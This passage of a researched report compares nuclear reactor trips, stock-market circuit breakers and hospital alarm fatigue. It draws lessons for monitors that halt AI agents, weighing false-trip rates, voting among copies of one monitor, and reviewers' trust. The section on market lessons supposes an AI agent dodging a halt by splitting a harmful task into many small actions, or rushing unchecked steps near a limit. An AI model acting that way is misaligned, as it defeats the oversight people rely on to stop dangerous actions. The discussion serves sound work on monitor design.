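Five of the 16 trips involved an undetected half-trip that a test then completed. Quinn and colleagues suggest displaying half-trips automatically so that staff can repair the failed part before testing another channel. Many plants can also bypass a channel for a limited time during testing. This turns 2-out-of-4 voting into 2-out-of-3, which still tolerates one misfire.

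### What brought the rate down

Much of the early improvement came from equipment outside the reactor. *Analysis of Reactor Trips Originating in Balance of Plant Systems* (Stetson, Gallagher and colleagues, 1990) examined 1,405 trips that began in the turbines, water supply, electrical systems and other equipment around the reactor. At 76 established reactors, these trips fell from 4.4 per year of operation in 1984 to about 2.4 in 1988. Nearly half of the 1,405 trips involved a failed component, and almost a third involved human actions. About 70% had a single cause, such as one broken part or one mistake.

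Owners of similar reactors worked on the problem together. The Westinghouse owners started a trip reduction programme in June 1985, after an industry body announced a goal of significantly fewer unnecessary trips. *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors* describes their review, which linked about 40% of automatic trips to the feedwater system. According to *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, design changes mainly made feedwater, turbine and electrical systems more reliable. Stetson and colleagues thought the more aggressive owners' programmes were "apparently" working. NEI attributes part of the later fall in trips to a search for single points of failure.

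Engineers also changed some trip points. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant*, a 1985 conference paper, describes heat and water-flow calculations that would let plants relax or remove several trip points without violating safety limits. Raising a trip point usually means accepting more missed trips, but these engineers worked from a calculated limit and argued that the old trip points left more margin than the plant needed.

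### Salem, 1983

The automatic trip at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed twice in four days. On 25 February 1983, during start-up, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. The manual switch worked because it used a different coil in the same breakers.

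The breakers had also failed on 22 February, and a manual trip had shut the reactor down then too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that instruments and computer data recorded the failure, but staff did not notice it and restarted the plant. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn relays and improper maintenance. The design was meant to be fail-closed, since a loss of power to the coil should have opened the breaker. The coil lost power as intended, but the worn mechanism did not move. Fail-closed design protects against the faults its designers anticipated, which may not include a stuck part.

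Salem is also a case of common-cause failure. The two breakers were the same model and had the same poor maintenance, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each breaker failed once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together once in a million. The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. Another warning came in January 1983, when the neighbouring Salem 2 reactor tripped. An NRC analysis of that trip treats one of the reactor's two trip trains as failed.

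After Salem, the NRC required many plants to connect the automatic signal to the second coil as well. This coil needs power to open the breaker, so on its own it would be fail-open. The first coil works when power is lost, and the second can force open a breaker that the first has failed to release. The NRC also required plants to test the two mechanisms separately while the reactor is running, and to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting.

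Those tests have a drawback, since nearly all the protection-system trips that Quinn and colleagues found happened during testing or maintenance. Quinn and colleagues suggest that plants might be able to test much less often. By the formulas in the previous section, doubling the time between tests would double the chance that a single channel has failed undetected, and would quadruple the chance of a missed trip with 2-out-of-3 voting. Fewer trips of any kind also mean fewer chances to discover a worn breaker.

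### What a reactor trip costs

Quinn and colleagues put the downtime at about two days when a reactor trips because it has lost its grid connection. Nothing is wrong with the reactor in such a case, so a false trip probably causes about the same downtime. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, two days of lost output is 48,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $2 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

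The average for all trips, including those with broken equipment to repair, is much higher. NukeWorker finds that over the last five years, reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power. At 41 trips a year, this comes to about 450 reactor-days, or 1.3% of the fleet's year. The true loss is somewhat smaller, because a reactor produces some electricity while it returns to full power.

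NRC inspectors also follow up every unplanned scram, according to *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), an industry paper that argues for dropping a related indicator. Riti notes that an earlier indicator, which counted scrams with a loss of normal cooling, raised concerns about its effect on operators' decisions. In 1989 the operators' own safety institute complained to the NRC about the emphasis on figures such as unplanned scrams. Because the main indicator includes manual scrams, an operator has a reason to hesitate before ordering one.

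### Expensive or dangerous?

Most reactor trips are mild. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 129 events connected with trips from 2020 to 2022, and 108 of them had no direct effect on the plant's ability to remove heat. These 108 include turbine failures and many manual trips as well as false trips.

Even so, each trip requires other equipment to operate, and some of it fails. After each of two trips at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, both reported in 2007, the same steam valve failed to close and the reactor cooled more than it should have. Operators had to isolate the steam by hand both times.

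Stetson and colleagues estimated how much such demands matter. In boiling-water reactors, the calculated frequency of a core melt differed by a factor of 2 to 4 depending on how often equipment outside the reactor caused trips. In pressurised-water reactors, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3. Equipment outside the reactor also started 23 of the 35 events they examined from 1984 to 1986 that each had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. These figures cover all trips of this kind, including those that began with a serious loss of cooling water, so they overstate the danger of a trip that happens while everything else is working.

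Restarting a reactor also carries risk. In the same study, nearly 30% of the trips happened below 25% power, a range reactors mostly pass through while starting up or shutting down. Problems with the water supply caused most of these low-power trips. A false trip at full power therefore sends the plant back through a stage where another trip is more likely. The failure at Salem on 25 February happened at that stage.

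### Oil, gas and chemical plants

Process plants have no comparable public log of trips. Much of their failure data is in company records or shared databases such as OREDA. Hauge and colleagues note in their field study that few people outside nuclear power have systematically examined field experience even of common-cause failures.

False trips that are rare for a single instrument add up in a large plant. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, a pressure transmitter that trips on its own detected faults causes a false trip about once in 88 years. At that rate, a plant with 200 of them, each able to stop production alone, would have more than two false trips a year. Real rates depend on the equipment and its maintenance.

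IEC 61511 gives plants much more freedom on false trips than on missed ones. A halt has to meet its safety integrity level, but the plant sets its own maximum rate of false trips, so a rate of one a year or one a century could comply. The NRC is stricter about reactors. When it introduced its present indicators in 2000, it generally set the thresholds so that about 95% of plants would have avoided closer attention based on their 1997–98 performance.

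The loss from each trip varies too much between plants for an average to be very useful. A unit that can restart within an hour loses little, while one that has to clear solidified product from its pipes may lose days. The danger of restarting matters more than this loss when choosing a design, because the earlier comparison of 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 voting depended on whether more than about 1 in 30,000 extra restarts ends in a serious accident.

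The share of accidents that happen during start-up isn't enough to show how dangerous each restart is. If a third of a company's accidents happen then, each restart may be very dangerous or fairly safe, depending on how many restarts there were. The risk also depends on why the plant was down. A restart after months of maintenance, with new parts and reopened pipes, carries different risks from a restart an hour after a gauge misfired. Until plants publish accidents per restart, with restarts after false trips listed separately, the threshold of 1 in 30,000 can't be compared with field data.

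### How far the record carries over to AI

The reactor record depends on staff being able to check whether a trip was justified. After a low-water trip, they can compare the gauges to find out how much water there was. If a monitor halts an AI agent because its actions look like sabotage, two reviewers can read the same log and disagree about whether the halt was justified. A developer may therefore find it hard to count its false trips, let alone reduce them.

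When reactor engineers proposed relaxing trip points, they could also refer to calculated safety limits. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for deception or sabotage, so they cannot tell how much margin a trip point leaves.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors do. Stetson and colleagues could follow the same 76 reactors for five years, and a repair to a water pump's controls stayed useful for decades. Developers replace AI models within months, so a false-trip rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, which may work differently and take on different tasks.

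Independent channels are also harder to obtain in AI systems. Five copies of one monitoring model will tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so voting among them gives little protection. Reactors face a similar problem as they adopt digital controls. The NRC has commissioned a study of operating data because the reliability and common-cause failures of such systems are hard to estimate. Plants have also seldom faced an intelligent opponent, although the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers was an exception.

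AI developers do have one large advantage over reactor staff, which is that they can learn faster. An American reactor now trips about once in two or three years, while an AI monitor can score millions of actions a day. A developer can also test a new trip point on stored records before letting it stop anything, and so can quickly find out how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. These tests give much less information about missed trips, because the records may contain few or no examples of real danger.

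The nuclear industry reduced its trips largely by fixing the equipment that kept causing them. An AI developer could similarly give agents clearer permissions and separate workspaces, so that fewer harmless jobs look like attacks. Raising the trip point is far easier, but without a calculated safety limit nobody can say how many more dangers the monitor will miss.

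## Do automatic trading halts calm markets?

Trading halts can prevent some sales at absurd prices, but there is little good evidence that they calm traders. Single-stock pauses happen thousands of times a year, so researchers can study them in detail. Market-wide halts are rare and usually come amid news that would have moved prices anyway. Unlike water in a steam generator, traders know where the trip point is and can act before the market reaches it.

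### Two kinds of halt

A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading on American stock markets when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

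The other mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, works on one stock at a time. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the steps. A central data system averages the prices of a stock's trades over the last five minutes to get a reference price. It then sets a band around that price, usually 5% on either side for large companies and 10% for smaller ones, and trades may not take place outside the band.

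For a large company with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Normal trading resumes if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise trading stops for five minutes, and the exchange then reopens the stock with an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price.

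Because the reference price follows the market, the band responds to the speed of a fall and not to its total size. A large company's shares could drop by 1% a minute for an hour, losing about 45%, without triggering a pause. The five-minute average would stay only about 3% above the current price, which is inside the band.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and about 11% of them led to trading pauses. The 10,763 pauses were 22.5% more than in 2024 and averaged about one per security. About 65% were in smaller companies' ordinary shares priced at $3 or more.

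### What is a false trip in a market?

Economists can't directly measure the right price of a share, so they look at what the price does after a pause. If it soon returns to its level before the move, the move probably came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. If it doesn't, traders had probably learned something about the company, and the pause only delayed their trades.

In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), SEC economists Moise and Flaherty applied this test to pauses from May to August 2014. Among large companies, the price reversed within a minute of reopening after 87% of pauses, although their figures imply only about 16 pauses. Smaller companies had more than 2,000. The price reversed after 46% of these and did not reverse after 1%. Moise and Flaherty treated the other 53% separately because they followed such thin trading. The test was lenient,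 since it counted a price as reversed if it was within 5% (or 10% for smaller companies) of the last trade before the pause.

It is debatable whether the reversals show that the pauses were false trips. The designers meant the 15-second limit state to deal with temporary shortages and the pause to deal with real news. By that standard, most of these pauses were unnecessary. But a pause also protects anyone who would have sold at the bottom. Some prices may have recovered because the pause gave buyers time to arrive, and those reversals look the same as ones that would have happened without a pause.

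The earlier rule, in force from 2010, paused a stock after its price moved 10% in five minutes. It acted on completed trades, so one mistaken trade could set it off. Under the new rule, pauses fell from 0.44 to 0.21 a day in large companies but rose from 0.49 to 29 a day in smaller ones. Moise and Flaherty suggest that narrower bands and bad reference prices caused the increase. If a stock had no opening trade, the system centred the first band halfway between the buyers' and sellers' quotes, which could be far from any realistic price. A later amendment replaced this midpoint with the previous day's closing price.

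### The morning of 24 August 2015

American shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, trading paused 1,278 times that day, including 1,058 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. About 80% of them had no pause at all. The fund industry's association, ICI, reports that some pauses came within a minute of a security opening or reopening.

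A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. But they need current prices for the holdings, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by SEC staff, also reports that the number of fund shares on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal in the opening minutes. Slow openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly even though those stocks had opened on time.

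The pauses also hindered the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, limited how far a price could move in a reopening auction, so a fund whose price had dropped 30% while its holdings had lost only 5% might need several auctions to recover. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that, in the SEC staff's view, these narrow limits slowed the rebound and may have caused more delays.

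Meanwhile, the market-wide halt did not trip. The index provider used prices from each company's main exchange, and for companies that had not yet opened on the NYSE it used the previous Friday's closing prices. The official index therefore fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% trip point. At current prices, the shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund had fallen 8%.

In effect, missing data made the safeguard fail open. A fail-closed version would have stopped the market when too many prices were missing, but it would also have stopped it on any morning when the NYSE opened slowly. It is also unclear whether a halt would have helped, because the S&P 500 fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, well before a 15-minute halt would have ended.

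### Why a halt might speed up a fall

In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described a possible side effect of trading halts. If a halt starts to look likely, an investor who planned to sell shares gradually over an afternoon has a reason to sell them all at once, before trading stops. When many investors do this, they push the price towards the trip point and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

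Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a similar result from a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. They can normally limit their losses by selling some shares as the price falls, but they cannot sell during a halt. They therefore have to sell beforehand to reduce their debts, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. Volatility and trading rise steeply as the price approaches the trip point. In a 2017 version of the study, Chen, Petukhov and Wang found that a rule that halts trading when prices fall lowers share prices and makes the market more likely to reach the trip point.

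In the model, the effect of a halt depends on why investors trade. If they trade mainly to share risk, a halt prevents useful trades, but if many of them trade on mistaken beliefs, it can leave investors better off overall.

The magnet effect complicates the choice of a trip point, because the cost rule described earlier assumes that the trip point doesn't change how often danger occurs. If the effect is strong, a lower trip point catches more falls but also causes some. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt on volatility instead of price, which weakens the effect in its model.

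### Whole-market halts in practice

The first American market-wide halt was on 27 October 1997. The rules at the time stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow Jones average fell 350 points, and for an hour at 550 points. The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. After the market reopened, it fell the remaining 200 points in less than half an hour, and the second halt ended the day's trading.

Goldstein and Kavajecz, whose 2004 study Moise and Flaherty summarise, found that buyers and sellers on the NYSE that day kept their offers in place until the first halt and then withdrew them. Trading sped up as the next halt grew more likely, as the magnet effect predicts, but this evidence comes from a single afternoon. In 1998 the SEC approved much wider trip points. The plan arose from concern that early halts might set off panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit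 Breakers' for Stock Trading*.

China's automatic trading halt took effect on 4 January 2016, and regulators suspended it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both trip points on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

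The narrow gap between the two trip points probably made the selling worse. When trading resumed after a 5% fall, another 2% drop would stop it until the next day, so anyone who needed cash had good reason to sell immediately. But the halt cannot explain the whole fall, because Chinese shares dropped much further later that month without it.

The United States had four halts in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. All four were at the 7% level.

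| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Critics can point out that on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which it had halted. Supporters can point out that it never fell as far as the 13% trip point. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

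ThinkAdvisor's *Stock market circuit breakers* (2020) quotes the NYSE's president, Stacey Cunningham, defending the first halt as giving investors time to understand the news. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule. Hui Chen, the first author of the study with the mathematical model, questioned whether such frequent pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock", according to MIT Sloan. The four halts provide little evidence about the magnet effect because three came within five minutes of the opening, when traders had hardly any time to rush to trade before a halt.

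South Korea has had market-wide halts more recently than the United States. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the halt on 6 November 2026 was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. It came at 9:03 a.m., after American technology shares fell overnight. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes an earlier halt, on 15 October, that stopped trading on both the KOSPI and the Kosdaq, the exchange's market for smaller companies.

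Ten halts in a year suggest that an 8% fall is no longer a rare emergency in Korea. The exchange halts trading after a fixed percentage fall, so halts become more frequent when the market is more volatile, whether or not trading has become disorderly. The Korean halts, particularly those in the middle of the day, should eventually give economists a much better test of whether halts calm markets than four American ones. On 26 June, for example, the index reached the trip point at about 12:10 p.m. as investors took profits on technology shares, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

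### Studies with a comparison

Markets are often calmer an hour after a crash than during it, with or without a halt, so a useful study needs to compare halted trading with similar trading that continued.

In a 1994 study, Lee, Ready and Seguin matched each halt in a single NYSE stock with a period when the price moved by a similar amount at the same time of day but trading continued. Volatility was 50% to 115% higher on the first full day after a halt than after the matching period. However, exchange staff ordered these halts, often because of important news, so the halted stocks may have been more volatile that day even without a halt.

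Kim and Rhee (1997) compared stocks in Tokyo that reached their daily price limit with stocks that almost did. The limits did not reduce volatility. Stocks that had reached the limit also kept moving in the same direction the next day more often than the others, which suggests that the limit had only delayed the change.

The American pauses introduced after 2010 did better in one respect. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) studied US markets from 2009 to 2012 and found that the pauses reduced extreme price moves but made prices less accurate. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to compare stocks with and without pauses. Pauses helped traders find a new price and often ended a run of falls or rises, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

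Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. In laboratory markets, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) found that people traded sooner when a halt was possible, although prices were no less accurate. Abad and Pascual (2007) did not find the effect on the Spanish exchange, where a stock that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders have little reason to rush if they can trade again so soon, so the strength of the effect may depend on how long a halt lasts and how certain the reopening is.

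A nearby market-wide halt may also strengthen the pull of price limits on individual stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that reached their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The size of the increase is uncertain because few stocks rose to their limits during the collapse.

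### Wrong bands and a missing halt

On 3 June 2024, the data system that publishes price bands for NYSE-listed stocks sent out incorrect bands, possibly because of a software update. About 40 stocks paused, including Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, although nothing had happened to the company. Its shares had been trading at more than $600,000 each, but trades appeared at $185.10 just before the pause. All the exchanges rely on the same published bands, so this was a common-cause failure that no exchange could overrule.

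The NYSE cancelled the $185.10 trades, but the stock stayed closed for almost two hours. During that time, some customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy at whatever the market price was when trading resumed, apparently hoping to pay about $185. Their orders went through at prices up to about $742,000. The brokerage took over many of the purchases and reported a loss of about $48 million.

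Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had the opposite problem on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers. On the eighth, customer orders activated old code that kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. The SEC later found that Knight sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to run the old code too.

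The single-stock pauses of the time gave little protection. They did not operate before 9:45, and Knight's trouble began at 9:30. They also depended on a stock's price moving 10%, and a heavily traded stock can absorb many mistaken orders without moving that much. An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have stopped its uncontrolled spending early, but the firm had no such limit.

### Starting again

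Most trading halts end after a fixed time, unlike the latching halts in process plants, so the exchange has to restart the market whether or not the cause has gone away. Christie and colleagues (2002), also summarised by Moise and Flaherty, compared two procedures on Nasdaq in 1997 and 1998. Some stocks reopened after a five-minute pause and others the next morning after a 90-minute one. The shorter pauses led to higher volatility and higher trading costs. A longer halt gives people more time to submit new orders, but it also leaves investors unable to sell for longer, which drives the rush to sell in Chen and colleagues' model.

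After August 2015, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed longer halts when buy and sell orders were still badly out of balance, and common reopening auctions across exchanges.

Reopening a halted stock is harder when few people are trading. American exchanges were due to start overnight sessions on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokerages and investment banks made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of that year. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges proposed simple bands about 20% above and below the evening's prices. The system would block trades outside the bands without pausing the stock. An exchange could still order a halt, but the stock would stay closed until the overnight session ended at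 4 a.m., when more traders would be available to set a price.

### Which lessons apply elsewhere?

A halt can change behavior before it happens if the people or software subject to it can tell that it is coming. An AI agent that sees it is near a usage limit might rush its remaining steps, including ones that deserve a check. An agent trying to avoid a halt might spread a harmful task over many small actions, much as a share price can fall by 1% a minute without leaving its band. A developer can keep the trip point secret, but then honest users can't plan around it. The size of these effects in AI systems is unknown, and the market studies suggest that it would depend heavily on the halt's design.

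Designers should also test connected halts together. In August 2015, the funds and the shares they held both had working pauses, but traders needed prices from both at once. If one AI agent supplies data to ten others, halting it may leave them working from old information or trigger their own halts. Software circuit breakers in cloud services have the same problem.

A restart needs its own plan, especially for requests that arrive during the halt. The Berkshire buyers placed orders based on a false price, and those orders were still waiting when trading resumed. An AI agent that restarts after two hours may likewise have a queue of instructions that no longer make sense. It is usually safest to cancel them and ask users to submit them again. This makes each false trip more disruptive, but it keeps the system from carrying out decisions that people made on bad information.

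## What do people do when most alarms and trips are false?

People who hear many false alarms often respond more slowly, and some switch the alarms off. They seem less likely to miss real danger when they can check for it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from alarms that only alert people, particularly in hospitals. It also matters for automatic halts, because they automate only the decision to stop. People still set the trip point, investigate each trip and restart the system, and they can bypass the halt if they lose patience with it.

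### Two and a half million alarms

An intensive care monitor raises an alarm when a reading such as heart rate leaves its limits, or when its software detects a dangerous heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day.

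Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six types that signal abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of the scientists agreed 95% of the time.

One patient produced 45% of the checked alarms, which could skew the average. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

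Many of the true alarms needed no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be fatal, but guidelines call for treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Among the other patients, monitors sounded roughly 3,500 alarms for this rhythm, of which 168 were true and 12 lasted long enough to need treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

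False alarms often had mundane causes. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like a deadly rhythm on six of the seven heart traces, while the seventh is normal and may not be on the bedside screen. In the patient with the most alarms, the heartbeat was too faint for the software to count reliably on six traces but clear enough on the seventh. Drew and colleagues recommend software that uses every available trace, which would improve the detector without changing the trip point.

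Some alarm limits were plainly wrong for the patient, though. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 but left it alone, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The monitors could also fail open. If the signal stayed noisy for too long, the monitor stopped checking for dangerous rhythms and sounded a foghorn tone. It would then miss any lethal rhythm until someone responded to the tone, on a ward where staff heard alarms all day.

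### Ignoring alarms or sorting them?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses reacted to them. They cite a 2010 death at a prestigious American hospital, where a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

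Alarm fatigue is hard to measure. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that researchers mostly relied on questionnaires, with only two studies using laboratory experiments. Questionnaires can show that nurses feel worn out by alarms, but not how many emergencies they miss.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia measured nurses' responses by matching video of them with the times of the alarms. According to HealthDay, they watched 38 nurses care for 100 patients. Almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, meaning they reflected a real reading, but only 50 were critical. Nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average. For half of all alarms, the response took 10.4 minutes or more.

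The first author, Christopher Bonafide, took this as evidence that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that two other nursing researchers found the delays "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. Bonafide's interpretation fits the figures better, since a nurse who hurries to every harmless alarm has less time for sick children. But 50 critical alarms are too few to settle the matter, because even with a perfect record on those 50, nurses could still be missing as many as 6% of critical alarms overall.

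The nurses also showed signs of fatigue. They responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Experienced nurses may have learned to ignore alarms, or they may have become better at telling which ones could wait.

### Fewer alarms

Hospitals can remove a large share of alarms fairly easily. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed alarms for real emergencies by 30 seconds.

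Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, programmed the monitors in two units of a children's hospital with delays and extra conditions for sounding an alarm. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit, and the effect lasted for at least two years. Emergency calls and transfers did not increase. But this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and emergencies are rare enough that a small rise in missed ones could have gone unnoticed.

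Wider alarm limits can also help. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a study in which a 15% adjustment to the limits for heart rate and breathing rate reduced unnecessary alarms by 43%, with no reported harm to patients.

Meetings about alarms have a more limited effect. In a randomised trial at a children's hospital, staff on four units met to discuss the patients with the most alarms, while four other units served as controls. Patients who were discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than patients who were not. But staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day, so total alarms on those units did not clearly fall.

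It is less certain that people start paying attention again once the false alarms have gone. After one group of intensive care units introduced an alarm management manual, the share of alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. In the rest, nurses still responded late, ignored the alarm, or silenced or disabled it without finding the cause. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found little direct evidence on whether staff in quieter units watch their patients better, or on whether improvements last.

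### A joystick and a gauge

Psychologists can use a simulation to study how people respond to a deliberately bad alarm, which a hospital cannot do with its nurses. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when it left its safe range. The gauge left that range in 40 of the 80 trials.

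One group worked without help, and the other three had an automated aid that announced failures aloud. The aid was perfect for one of these groups but right in only 60% of trials for the other two, because it either gave false alarms or missed failures.

| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Seconds to respond to an announced failure | Score for telling failures from normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
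| None | – | – | 0.9 (no announcement) | 3.0 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They seem to have checked the gauge after each announcement before trusting it, which slowed them down. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its rare announcements as quickly as students with a perfect aid.

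Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is being willing to leave things alone while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, but here they seemed to reduce reliance too. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet they steered worse during those periods, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the aid as a whole.

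If that is right, false trips lead people to take attention away from other work, even on days when nothing trips. The usual cost calculation leaves this out. The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and real failures were far more common than in a hospital or a plant. Students who missed a real failure also had little to lose beyond part of a bonus.

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined results from earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70%. That figure is a poor guide for halts that guard against rare dangers. If danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, a halt that never trips is right 99.9% of the time but misses every danger. The share of trips that are genuine is more informative, because a person who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true.

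### Why air traffic controllers did better

Working air traffic controllers did not behave like the students. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to study 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% of the warnings were false, controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore the true ones or respond to them late. Aircraft at those facilities did not come too close more often, either.

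Five facilities is a small sample for such a comparison, but Wickens and colleagues noticed that controllers often acted before the warning sounded, which may explain the result. Controllers follow the same aircraft on their own screens, so the warning only adds to what they already know. The students had to work hard to check their gauge, and a nurse in the corridor cannot see the patient. False alarms probably do the most harm to people who rely on the alarm for information.

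False warnings may still require extra effort from air traffic controllers. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined a system in which experts classed 99.9% of the warnings as false. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% reported poorer awareness of the traffic.

When an AI agent is halted, a reviewer who can read what it did and check the affected files is in a position like a controller's. If the reviewer sees only a risk score, there is little evidence to use except the monitor's past record, and when most of its alerts were false, the natural guess is that the next one is false too.

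### Milford Haven, 1994

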